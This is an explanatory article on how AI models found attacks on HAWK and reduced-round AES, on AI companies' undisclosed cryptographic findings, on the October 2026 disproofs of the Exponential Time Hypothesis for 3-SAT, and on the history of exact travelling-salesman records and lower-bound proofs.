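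A 96-core server using the new attack should recover a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, in about 3 hours and 42 minutes, according to The Hacker News (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the model needed about 60 hours for the research. Anthropic told the designers in June, before publishing. Key length is a poor guide to safety against this kind of weakness, because an attacker doesn't have to search through all the possible keys.

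The AES result is more modest. Cryptographers often attack versions of a cipher with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full version has. A meet-in-the-middle attack on seven-round AES-128 already existed, and Claude found how to remove a step in which the attacker had to guess among 256 possibilities. The attack became 200 to 800 times faster, which equals 8 to 10 doublings of computing power, or about 15 to 20 years of hardware progress at one doubling every two years. The new attack does not work on the full cipher, which has three more rounds.

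The researchers gave the model a good deal of direction. Willison (2026) quotes their published prompts, in which they complain that models assume such problems are impossible and don't try. They also repeatedly told the model to stick to a target worth publishing. Estimates of how many weaknesses AI can find therefore depend partly on how hard people have pushed it to look.

A third result changed how fast the running time grows without making any real key easier to break. In November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum method for some problems on structured lattices, the kind that underlies several post-quantum standards. For a fixed number of components, the method's running time is quasi-polynomial, of the form n^(c·log n), where n measures the size of each component. This grows far more slowly than 2^n. If c = 1 and the logarithm is base 2, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the running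 time from 2^64 to 2^81, while 2^n rises from 2^256 to 2^512.

But even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest standard keys, according to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers. The standards also raise security by adding components while keeping n at 256, so an attacker gains little when the number of operations grows more slowly with n. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon and cannot yet tell whether they will threaten real keys. It advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards and to choose the highest security level they can. Knodel (2026) similarly argues in *How to Respond Not if but When* that even a proof that P = NP would matter to cryptography only to the extent that the resulting methods were fast in practice.

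### The weaknesses that nobody has published

CIRG's appearance added to existing rumours of something larger, including a polynomial-time method for factoring. With such a method, breaking RSA would no longer be a hard problem. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, found no public evidence of one, and the *Is RSA broken?* site still listed 2,048-bit RSA as unbroken on 1 December.

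On 2 December the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, and two other US offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery, according to a report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai 2026). On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said jointly that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The post-quantum standards are unaffected. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods.

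Outsiders can still only infer which ciphers are involved. Soghoian (2026) collects the clues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Cloudflare's chief executive, who said the company had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are affected. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that P-256, a very common 256-bit curve, was "broken", but noted that cryptographers use the word in their own sense.

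In that sense, a cipher is broken when an attack needs less computation than its designers said any attack would, even if the attack remains impossible in practice. The best public attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2^128 steps on an ordinary computer. An attack that took 2^100 steps would be about 270 million times faster but still too expensive for anyone to run, while one that took 2^60 would expose much of the internet's traffic. No public information shows where the new attacks fall between such figures. Both companies have nonetheless moved up the replacement of their own vulnerable systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

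Zhang argues that AI threatens cryptography mainly by speeding up the discovery of attacks, and less by adding computing power. The HAWK result supports this, and the undisclosed weaknesses probably do too. Defenders can switch to a cipher based on different mathematics, which forces the attacker back into an exponential search if the new problem is as hard as they believe. Switching does not protect messages already sent, and according to the NSA's advisory, adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read once they have the means.

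## Satisfiability and the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

With a well-designed cipher, trying a wrong key gives the attacker no hint about the right one. A wrong setting in a 3-SAT switch puzzle does give a hint, because it breaks at least one rule, and at least one of the switches in that rule must be wrong. Since the 1980s researchers have used such hints to lower the growth factor b, and lowering b multiplies the size of the puzzles that can be solved. From 1999 on, many of them also believed that b had a floor, a value above 1 that no method could get below. In October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic proved that there is no such floor. But the guarantees they proved for their methods are better than the older ones only on puzzles too large for any computer to store.

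### From 2^n to 1.307^n

Take the rule "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is on, or switch 3 is on". Brute-force search tries all eight settings of these three switches, including the one that breaks the rule. A better method considers three cases: switch 1 is on; switch 1 is off and switch 2 is on; or both are off and switch 3 is on. Every setting that obeys the rule falls into exactly one of the cases, which leave n − 1, n − 2 and n − 3 switches to decide. So the work satisfies

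T(n) = T(n − 1) + T(n − 2) + T(n − 3),

and the growth factor solves 1 = 1/x + 1/x² + 1/x³, which gives x ≈ 1.84. With a budget of 2^60 steps, and ignoring polynomial factors, the solvable size rises from 60 switches to 68.

Cook (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that Monien and Speckenmeyer's 1985 algorithm lowers the base to the golden ratio, about 1.618. After fixing a few switches, the algorithm checks whether that choice satisfies every rule that mentions them. If it does, the choice cannot rule out a solution, so the algorithm keeps it without trying the alternatives. Otherwise, some rule that mentions a fixed switch is still unsatisfied and has at most two other switches that could satisfy it. Branching on that rule takes only two cases, so T(n) = T(n − 1) + T(n − 2), and the solvable size is 86.

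Uwe Schöning's 1999 method starts from a random setting. While the setting breaks any rule, the method picks a broken rule and flips one of its three switches at random. After 3n flips without success, it starts again from a new random setting.

To see why this works, suppose the puzzle has a solution and the current setting differs from it in d switches. The solution obeys the broken rule, so at least one of that rule's switches is wrong. A random flip therefore brings the setting one step closer to the solution with a probability of at least 1/3, and otherwise takes it one step further away. Such a walk tends to drift away, but it still gets from distance d to distance 0 with a probability of about (1/2)^d. In other words, each wrong switch at the start halves the chance of success and each right one leaves it unchanged. Since a random start gets each switch right half the time, the average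 chance per attempt is about

(1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/2)^n = (3/4)^n,

and the method needs about (4/3)^n attempts. For 30 switches that is some 5,600 attempts, where brute-force search might need a billion. Most of the successes come from lucky starts with only a third of the switches wrong. If the puzzle has no solution, the method can't prove it. After twenty times the expected number of attempts it can report that there is probably none, with about a 1 in 500 million chance of having missed one.

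The PPSZ algorithm, named after Paturi, Pudlák, Saks and Zane, also relies on chance. It goes through the switches in a random order. If the rules and the switches already set force the next switch to be on or off, it sets the switch that way. Otherwise, it tosses a coin. A run succeeds if every toss comes out right, so the fewer tosses it needs, the more likely it is to succeed.

Suppose the puzzle has exactly one solution, in which switch 7 is on. Turning switch 7 off must then break some rule, such as "switch 2, 5 or 7 is on" if 2 and 5 are off in the solution. If a run has already set 2 and 5 correctly when it reaches 7, this rule forces 7 on and saves a toss. In a random order, 7 comes last of the three with probability 1/3. The same reasoning applies to every switch, so a run tosses for at most two-thirds of them on average, and finding the solution takes about 2^(2n/3), or 1.59^n,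 runs.

PPSZ gets the rest of its advantage from combining rules. If switch 5 comes after switch 7, the rule above does not settle 7 on its own. But turning 7 off and 5 on does not give a solution, so it must break another rule. From that second rule, the method may find that 5 can't be on while 7 is off, which means 7 has to be on. Following such chains of rules lowers the share of switches that need a toss to 2·ln 2 − 1, or about 0.386. The method then needs about 1.307^n runs, and Timon Hertli later proved the same bound for puzzles with more than one solution.

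| Method | Steps | Solvable size with 2^60 steps | With 2^80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force search | 2^n | 60 | 80 |
| Branching on a rule | 1.84^n | 68 | 91 |
| Monien and Speckenmeyer | 1.618^n | 86 | 115 |
| Schöning | 1.333^n | 145 | 193 |
| PPSZ | 1.307^n | 155 | 207 |

With 155 switches, brute-force search would need 2^95 (about 4 × 10^28) times as much computing power as PPSZ. Extra computing power is also more useful with PPSZ. A millionfold increase lets PPSZ handle 52 more switches, compared with 20 more for brute-force search.

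Refinements of PPSZ have since lowered the base by less than 0.001. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) gives the best earlier bounds as 2^(0.3865n) for randomized algorithms and 2^(0.4092n), or about 1.328^n, for deterministic ones. Counting the solutions is harder than finding one, and the best earlier counting algorithm takes about 1.637^n steps. All these figures are worst-case guarantees, but practical solvers handle many much larger industrial problems.

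### What the hypothesis ruled out

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) state it in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, there is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in O(2^(εn)) time. The same ε applies to every algorithm, including those not yet invented. If the hypothesis were true, researchers might keep lowering the growth factor but could never get it below 2^ε, and 2^60 steps would never be enough for many more than 60/ε variables.

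The hypothesis was the strongest theoretical support for the argument from exponential cost. It implied that methods could improve only up to some point, after which only more computing power would help. But it gave no value for ε. With 2^60 steps, the limit would be about 200 switches if ε were 0.3, but about 6,000 if ε were 0.01, which is almost forty times what PPSZ can guarantee. So even someone who accepted the hypothesis had no reason to think that people were already close to the limit.

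Researchers mostly used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to derive limits for other problems. If any 3-SAT puzzle can be translated into, for example, a similarly sized puzzle about quarrelling party guests, then a subexponential method for the party puzzle would also give one for 3-SAT, which the hypothesis rules out. According to Brunner and colleagues, the literature contains hundreds if not thousands of such results.

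The evidence for all of them was much like the evidence that AES is secure. Many capable people had looked for a better method and failed.

### Two disproofs in October 2026

An internal research version of Claude found such a method on 16 October 2026, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). It wrote 14 million tokens (word fragments), perhaps a hundred novels' worth, without human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI's preprint, based on the work of one of its models, is dated 17 October. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October, and Anthropic posted its paper the next day.

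Both algorithms solve 3-SAT in at most

2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

steps, where the O hides a constant factor in the exponent. For sparse puzzles, in which the number of rules is at most a fixed multiple of the number of switches, the log log n drops out. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for every ε > 0 the algorithms eventually need fewer than 2^(εn) steps.

Each company also had its proof checked in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal argument. A reader still has to check that the theorem in Lean matches the one in the paper. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that OpenAI's Lean version covers a slightly weaker bound, with (log log n)² in the exponent instead of log log n. The weaker bound is still subexponential, so it also disproves the hypothesis. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*,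 compared the Lean statement with the intended result and found it correct.

许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, published by China Science Daily, that OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand and check the result before publication. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves. OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Impagliazzo called the first version they received completely unreadable, and the group produced a clearer one before anything was made public. The group planned to write a fully human-readable proof and hold two review meetings, one online before the end of the year and one in person in 2027.

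Simpler proofs soon followed. Cook mentions one that Shiva Kintali posted on the day of OpenAI's announcement. It omits the exact bound and shows only that 3-SAT takes at most about 2^(εn) steps for every ε > 0. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by a different method, also with a weaker bound than the original papers.

Whether it is worthwhile for a solver to look for a better method depends on how much computation the search takes. Here the model needed only 14 million tokens, in addition to the computation used to train it, to find what specialists had not found in 27 years.

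### How the algorithms work

Both algorithms count the solutions of a puzzle, so a count above zero means that one exists. Dias and Lima explain the main version of OpenAI's method as follows. Each rule gets a score of 1 if a given setting obeys it and 0 if not. Multiplying the scores for each setting, then adding up the products over all settings, gives the number of solutions. Computing this sum directly takes 2^n products.

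Far fewer settings would need to be tried if the puzzle split into independent parts. If 100 switches formed two groups of 50, and every rule mentioned switches from only one group, someone could count the solutions for each group and multiply the two counts, trying 2 × 2^50 settings instead of 2^100. Hard puzzles don't split this way, because however the switches are grouped, many rules mention switches from different groups. OpenAI's algorithm therefore constructs altered puzzles that do split, and works back from them to the original.

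Take again the three-switch puzzle with five solutions, in which at least one of switches 1 and 2 must be on, and at least one of switches 2 and 3. The two rules share switch 2. Now write 1 for on and 0 for off, and change what the second rule reads. In place of switch 2, it reads a blend,

(1 − T) · switch 2 + T · switch 3,

where T is a number that the algorithm can turn up or down like a dial. If switch 3 is on, the second rule holds whatever T is, and three settings of switches 1 and 2 obey the first rule. They contribute 3 to the total. If switch 3 is off, the second rule's score equals the blend, which is 1 − T when switch 2 is on and 0 when it is off. Two settings with switch 2 on obey the first rule, so they contribute 2(1 − T). The total is 5 − 2T.

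At T = 0 the puzzle is the original one and the total is 5. At T = 1 the second rule reads switch 3 twice and no longer reads switch 2, so the puzzle splits into two separate parts. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings between them and switch 3 has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. Someone who knows that the total lies on a straight line with a slope of −2 can work back from 3 at T = 1 to 5 at T = 0 without counting the original puzzle's good settings directly.

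In a larger puzzle, the line becomes a curve, given by a polynomial in T. To reconstruct it, the algorithm computes the total at several positions of the dial where the puzzle splits, along with the slope at each position, the rate at which the slope changes, and so on. The algorithm also can't cut every link between the teams at once, so each team has a few summaries, such as how many of its switches are on, and the other teams' rules use only those summaries. Fixing their values makes the teams independent again, but the algorithm has to go through every combination of values.

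The algorithm still has to try the settings inside a team, go through the summaries, and compute the slopes and higher rates of change. Smaller teams shorten the first task but need more summaries. Using fewer dial positions means computing more rates of change at each, which is slow because they involve several teams at once. Most of the difficulty of the proof is in keeping the time for all three tasks well below 2^n. The construction lets the number of teams grow only about as fast as √log n divided by (log log n)², which is why the gain over brute-force search is so small. OpenAI's stronger bound comes from an appendix to the preprint, where the algorithm merges small tables of numbers step by step across a network instead of using a dial.

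Anthropic's algorithm also works with tables. As Majdoddin describes it, the algorithm divides the rules into clusters and gives each cluster its own copy of the switches it mentions. Tests between the clusters then check that copies of the same switch agree. The algorithm replaces these tests with an exactly equal sum of positive and negative terms. Each term takes little computation if the clusters are merged in the right order, which differs from term to term. After merging, a smaller problem of the same kind remains, and the algorithm repeats the procedure.

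The square root in the bound comes from this repetition. Each additional level roughly squares the number of clusters the puzzle must have and divides the exponent, as a share of n, by about √2. Squaring a number doubles its logarithm, so this share shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the logarithm. Halving the share takes two levels, which raises the required size to the fourth power. A puzzle with a thousand rules would have to grow to a trillion rules for the share to halve.

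### How slowly the exponent falls

For a running time of 2^√n, the exponent soon becomes a tiny fraction of n. Under the new bounds, that fraction shrinks much more slowly, even if the hidden constant is 1. The table gives each exponent as a share of n, using natural logarithms as OpenAI's preprint does. The share is 1 for brute-force search and 0.386 for PPSZ at every size.

| Switches (n) | 2^√n | New bound, sparse puzzles | New bound, all puzzles |
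|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| 10^6 | 0.001 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| 10^12 | 0.000001 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 10^80 | 10^−40 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| 10^1,000 | 10^−500 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

With a constant of 1, the bound for all puzzles would drop below PPSZ's at about 10^79 switches, which is about a tenth of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The true constants are larger, but OpenAI did not state them in its preprint, so Dias and Lima first computed what various values would imply. With a constant of 2, the bound for all puzzles falls below the 2^n of brute-force search only beyond 10^32 switches, with 3 only beyond 10^126, and with 10 only beyond 10^3,517. They then worked through OpenAI's proof for sparse puzzles and found a constant of about 600,000 for random puzzles with about 4.26 rules per switch, the ratio at which random puzzles typically stop having solutions.

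Szeider examined the algorithm itself, which chooses its parameters according to the size of the input. For small inputs, those parameters reduce it to an exhaustive search. The algorithm in the main text of OpenAI's preprint only searches exhaustively on inputs with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. The better one in the appendix does the same below 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. Above that size the algorithm starts to use a cleverer method, but its proven running time does not drop below 2^n until the inputs are much larger.

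Anthropic's algorithm starts to help at smaller sizes, though these are still absurdly large. According to its paper, for puzzles with as many rules as switches, the bound beats brute-force search only above about 2^8,000 rules. Majdoddin compared the algorithm with the best earlier methods, which are harder to beat than brute force, and then improved several of its components.

| Algorithm | Puzzles | What happens at this size | Size |
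|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, main text | all | stops being exhaustive search (Szeider) | 2^(10^10) switches |
| OpenAI, appendix | all | stops being exhaustive search (Szeider) | 2^131,071 switches and rules |
| OpenAI, appendix | sparse | guarantee may first beat 2^n (Dias and Lima) | over 2^(10^9) switches and rules |
| Anthropic | 5 rules per switch | guarantee beats 2^n (Szeider) | 2^275,616 rules |
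| Anthropic | 4.26 rules per switch | guarantee beats earlier methods (Majdoddin) | 2^552,042 rules |
| Anthropic, improved | 4.26 rules per switch | guarantee beats earlier methods (Majdoddin) | 2^10,766 rules |
| Anthropic, improved | all | guarantee beats earlier methods (Majdoddin's estimate) | 2^(8.6 × 10^9) switches |

Majdoddin's figures leave out the smaller terms of the running time, so the true sizes are somewhat larger. The lowest figure is about 2^420 rules, or more than 10^126, for puzzles with one rule per switch.

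Nobody has a practical version, and according to Majdoddin both companies' papers state that the algorithms are not meant to be run. Majdoddin reduced the general figure for Anthropic's algorithm from 2^(2.2 × 10^12) switches to 2^(8.6 × 10^9), which is still far too large to be practical. He also proved that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can gain anything for general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 switches, whatever its constants. A useful method would have to merge clusters in a way that no known construction does, and he argues that even this would not be enough.

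Dias and Lima found a different kind of limit for one version of OpenAI's algorithm, the one that scores every rule directly. To split a tangled puzzle at some position of the dial, many blends must lose their original switch at once. The weight of that switch is 1 when T = 0, and because it is a polynomial in T, it can reach 0 at only a few positions. So on random puzzles this version takes at least 2^(c√n) steps for some constant c. This limit doesn't apply to OpenAI's other two versions, which work differently. Both results concern particular methods, and neither rules out an unrelated method that is faster on puzzles of ordinary size.

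### What is left of the exponential premise

The disproof removes a theoretical premise of the argument. For 3-SAT, any growth factor above 1 can be improved on, so in principle the amount that each doubling of computing power adds to the solvable size is no longer fixed. It grows with the size of the puzzle, but extremely slowly. If the hidden constant in the bound for sparse puzzles were 1, a doubling would add about four switches to a puzzle with a million switches and about five to one with a trillion. With PPSZ, it adds 2.6 at any size. For every formula that fits in a computer, the best worst-case guarantees are still the exponential ones known before October.

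Brunner and colleagues recommend returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older and weaker conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because n/√log n eventually exceeds n^0.99, n^0.999 and every similar power. Most of the old limits on other problems survive with slightly smaller exponents, so many theorists had to change less than they feared. Brunner and colleagues contrast this with WIRED, which called decades of computer science research "irrelevant" in a headline.

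The weaker hypothesis would support the argument from exponential cost almost as well as the stronger one. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the largest problem size a solver could handle in 2^B steps would grow at most in proportion to B. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, it could grow faster, but in the long run more slowly than B^1.01. With a method that took 2^√n steps, it would grow as B², and the returns to computing power would be quite different. No one has found such a method for 3-SAT or proved that none exists. Brunner and colleagues have set out which weaker hypotheses theorists could use instead if the Satisfiability Hypothesis also fails.

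The result carries over to only some problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists independent set, the problem of the quarrelling guests, among those that now have subexponential methods. According to the paper, no such method is known for several problems in which the chosen items must form one connected piece. A natural way of writing "these items are connected" as a 3-SAT puzzle takes on the order of n·log n switches, and the extra factor of log n outweighs the √log n that the new algorithms save. The algorithms also don't help with satisfiability puzzles whose rules can be any length. For those puzzles, Brunner and colleagues describe as still open the conjecture that no algorithm improves on 2^n to 2^((1−ε)n), even allowing for a polynomial factor in the number of rules.

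A few consequences concern tasks close to 3-SAT. Majdoddin points out that Anthropic's method can also count, for every number j, the settings that obey exactly j rules. For sparse puzzles, it can therefore find the setting that obeys the most rules in subexponential time, even when none obeys them all. In *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT*, Goenka and Jhanwar (2026) apply both algorithms to a procedure by which a powerful computer proves to a weak one how many solutions a puzzle has. The weak computer sends a series of random queries and needs only polynomial time. The powerful one used to need exponential time to answer them, but now needs only subexponential time for sparse puzzles. In both applications, as in the new algorithms themselves, the speedup grows too slowly with puzzle size to be of practical use.

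The new running times still grow faster than every polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. A month after Aaronson (2026) passed on OpenAI's result, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reported a result of the opposite kind, OpenAI's proof that the time needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows essentially as n^(9/4). An earlier proof had supplied a method that fast, and the new one shows that no method can be faster. Aaronson had never expected such a limit to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. A proof of P ≠ NP would give 3-SAT its first superpolynomial lower bound that does not depend on people's failure to find a better method.

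## The travelling salesman problem

The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 improved the worst-case guarantee but did not help people solve actual puzzles. By contrast, the best guarantee for the general travelling salesman problem has barely changed since the 1960s, but the largest problem anyone has solved exactly has grown from 49 cities to 85,900.

### From 49 cities to 85,900

Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson (1954), in *Solution of a Large-Scale Traveling-Salesman Problem*, showed that a particular tour of 49 American cities is the shortest by road. The cities were Washington, D.C., and one in each of the then 48 states. According to the University of Waterloo, they simplified the task by leaving out seven cities in the north-east, including Baltimore and New York. The shortest tour of the other 42 went directly from Washington to Boston. The shortest road between them passes through the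 missing seven, so adding those cities back did not lengthen the tour.

The table gives the main later records from a list at the University of Waterloo. The last column is a counterfactual, which assumes that a 1954 computer could have handled at most 49 cities with the method of Bellman, Held and Karp, and that computing power then doubled every 19 months, growing ten-billionfold by 2006. The method takes about n²·2^n steps for n cities.

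| Year | Cities solved | Solved by | Held–Karp with faster computers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 49 | Dantzig, Fulkerson, Johnson | 49 |
| 1971 | 64 | Held, Karp | 59 |
| 1977 | 120 | Grötschel | 63 |
| 1980 | 318 | Crowder, Padberg | 65 |
| 1987 | 2,392 | Padberg, Rinaldi | 69 |
| 1994 | 7,397 | Applegate, Bixby, Chvátal, Cook | 73 |
| 1998 | 13,509 | the same four | 76 |
| 2001 | 15,112 | the same four | 78 |
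| 2004 | 24,978 | the same four and Helsgaun | 80 |
| 2006 | 85,900 | the same four, Espinoza, Goycoolea and Helsgaun | 81 |

Ten billion is about 33 doublings, and each adds slightly less than one city because of the factor n². Faster computers alone would therefore have added about 32 cities in 52 years, or five with brute-force search. Even these estimates are too high, because the Held–Karp method takes more than 10^18 steps for 49 cities, or about 43 years at a billion steps a second. For 81 cities it would also have to store some 10^26 partial routes, and *Improved space-time tradeoff for TSP via extremal set systems* (2026) calls exponential memory a greater practical obstacle than exponential time. Nearly all of the growth in the record depended on better methods. In 1987 the record went from 318 cities to 532, then 666, then 2,392, too quickly for faster hardware to be the reason.

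Popular accounts of the problem often assume brute-force search. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes the Washington Post as saying that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. That is about right if the laptop measures every possible tour, at almost a billion a second. But Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* reports that a desktop computer found the shortest walk to 383 mountain peaks in 0.88 seconds.

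The 85,900 "cities" of the 2006 record are points in a circuit-design problem from Bell Laboratories, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. Twenty years later, in August 2026, the university's *Traveling Salesman Problem*, the home page of the mathematician William Cook's project, still listed no larger solved instance. It also advertised a $1,000 prize for a 100,000-city problem that Robert Bosch created in 2009 so that a good tour draws the Mona Lisa in one continuous line. An optimal solution would set a new record, according to the university's *Mona Lisa TSP Challenge*. The March 2025 tour of South Korean bars is the largest solved on a road map, but it has about 4,000 fewer stops than the overall record.

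### How to prove that a tour is the shortest

The Korean problem has roughly 2 × 10^367,308 possible tours, so nobody could have proved the answer by comparing them all. The proof instead uses a lower bound, a length that no tour can be shorter than. Any tour of exactly that length is therefore a shortest one.

A small example shows where lower bounds come from. Suppose there are six towns, three on each of two islands. Driving between any two towns on the same island takes 2 hours. A fast ferry links each town to the one opposite in 1 hour, and every other crossing takes 3 hours. One round trip visits the three towns on the first island, takes a fast ferry, visits the three on the second and takes a fast ferry back. Its four drives and two ferries take 10 hours. Can any round trip be quicker?

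The first step is to describe a trip with numbers. Each link between two towns gets a 1 if the trip uses it and a 0 if not. Since the traveller arrives at every town once and leaves it once, the numbers on the links at each town must add up to 2. Finding the quickest trip is hard when every number has to be 0 or 1. Allowing fractions, which Cook compares to sending half a salesman along each branch of a fork in the road, gives a much easier problem called the linear relaxation. A standard technique called linear programming can solve it even when the problem is very large.

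In the island example, the best fractional solution uses all three fast ferries in full and half of each of the six drives, which takes 3 × 1 + 6 × ½ × 2 = 9 hours. The relaxation also allows every real round trip, so no round trip can take less than 9 hours. The 10-hour trip is at most an hour longer than the fastest one.

The next step is to add a rule that every real trip satisfies but the fractional solution violates. A round trip must cross between the islands an even number of times, so a traveller who takes all three fast ferries must also take a slow one. The number of fast ferries minus the number of slow ones is therefore at most 2 for any real trip, but it is 3 in the fractional solution. Any solution uses six links. Six drives would take 12 hours, and each fast ferry used instead of a drive saves an hour, while each slow one adds an hour. The new rule limits the saving to 2 hours,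 which raises the lower bound to 10 hours. This proves that no trip is faster than the 10-hour one, without the need to check any of the other 59.

A cutting plane is a rule that removes some of the fractional solutions without removing any tour. Dantzig and his colleagues introduced the approach in 1954. One important family of cutting planes, the subtour rules, keeps the tour in one piece. Without them, the shortest solution may consist of several separate loops, since every city in a loop still has two links. The subtour rules require the numbers on the links leading out of any group of cities to add up to at least 2. There are about as many of these rules as there are groups of cities, which is far too many to write down. A solver therefore starts with a few rules and adds those that its latest solution breaks.

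If the solver runs out of useful rules while a gap remains, it splits the problem into cases, a technique called branch and bound. In the island example, one case can include the drive between the first two towns, fixing that link at 1, and the other can exclude it, fixing the link at 0. This raises the lower bound to 10 hours in both cases, even without the rule about ferries. In a larger problem, each case may need more cutting planes or a further split. The solver drops, or prunes, a case once its lower bound reaches the length of the best known tour, since the case then can't contain a shorter one. Pruning saves more work when the best known tour is shorter.

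Good starting tours come from heuristics. The Danish computer scientist Keld Helsgaun wrote the program LKH, which repeatedly shortens a tour by removing a few links and reconnecting the pieces. Cook sent Helsgaun the Korean data on 10 December 2024. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Helsgaun replied an hour later with a tour of 15,399,990 seconds, and the next day merged 47 tours into one of 15,386,177 seconds, about 178 days of walking. This second tour was optimal, and the first was less than four hours, or 0.09 percent, longer.

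Proving this took until March, using Concorde, the program Applegate, Bixby, Chvátal and Cook had used to set earlier records. The University of Waterloo reports a similar history for a tour of 40,426 Japanese convenience shops. Helsgaun found the shortest tour in 16 hours, and the proof came about two months later. Most of the elapsed time in these projects went into proving that no shorter tour existed.

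### What the road tours cost

The same page lists five road tours that the Waterloo group has solved since 2016. The processor times are for a single core of the group's server, and the totals are very rough.

| Stops | Year | Cases in the search | Search time (core-years) | Total (core-years) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 179 | 231 | 10 months |
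| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 201 | 250 | 18 months |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 90 | 97 | 6 months |
| 40,426 Japanese shops | 2024 | 113,651 | 23 | 43 | 2 months |
| 81,998 South Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 10 | 44 | 3 months |

The Korean problem has 65 percent more stops than the American one, yet took about a fifth of the computing time and 1/390 as many cases. The group had changed its strategy, spending longer on cutting planes before branching. At each branch it tried 16 ways of dividing the problem before choosing one, which made each branch slower but left far fewer of them. Cook admits that the group may just have been lucky with this instance, because it can't do enough runs of this size to compare techniques properly.

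The largest instances also needed a good deal of human judgment. The researchers adjusted the method during the run, using the gap between the lower bound and Helsgaun's tour to decide when to stop adding rules and start branching. For a smaller instance, a tour of 2,141 bars in Daejeon, they could start Concorde with its default settings and wait.

### How the running time grows

Records show what experts can do with one chosen instance and months of work. To learn how the running time grows more generally, Hoos and Stützle, in *On the Empirical Scaling of Run-time for Finding Optimal Solutions*, measured Concorde on many random instances of different sizes. The median time grows roughly as

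1.24^√n.

This growth in running time is subexponential. Each doubling of computing power raises √n by about 3.2, since 1.24^3.2 ≈ 2, where n is the number of cities. A doubling therefore adds more cities when the solver can already handle more. A solver that can handle 1,000 cities gains about 210, and one that can handle 10,000 gains about 650. With the Held–Karp method, a doubling would add at most one city.

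If Concorde's running time followed the formula exactly, a ten-billionfold increase in computing power would take a solver from 49 cities to about 13,000. With the Held–Karp method, the same increase would take it from 49 to only 81. Faster computers therefore account for part of the record's growth, but only because better methods had made them much more useful.

The formula is a poor guide at the sizes of the records, though. The University of Waterloo's *IDA8197* reports that Concorde solved a circuit problem with 8,197 points in 2017 in just under 23 hours on one core. By the formula, a problem the size of the Korean one should take about 10^18 times as long, but the Korean one took only about 17,000 times as long. The two instances are of different kinds, and Cook's group put far more care into the Korean one. The records also include only problems that were solved, which creates a selection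 effect. The formula describes the median time for much smaller random instances, and even its figure for 10,000 cities is an extrapolation.

For cities in a plane with straight-line distances, there is also a proven guarantee of the same general form. One algorithm solves every such instance in at most 2^(c·√n) steps, for some constant c. Roughly speaking, one can draw a closed curve that has a fair share of the cities on each side and that the shortest tour crosses only about √n times. The algorithm can try each possible set of crossings and solve the two sides separately. Brunner and colleagues show that if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, no algorithm can reduce the exponent to n^0.49 or any other fixed power below the square root, so this guarantee is close to the best possible. In three dimensions the corresponding power is 2/3, so the problem is harder in the worst case.

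With arbitrary distances, the guarantees are much worse. *TSP Escapes the O(2^n n^2) Curse* (Stoian, 2024) gave the first improvement on the n²·2^n bound in sixty years, but it divides the time only by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n, leaving the base of the exponential at 2. In September 2026, *Breaking the 2^n barrier for directed hamiltonicity* (Koana and Kumabe, 2026) lowered the base for the related problem of deciding whether a map of one-way roads allows any round trip that visits each city exactly once.

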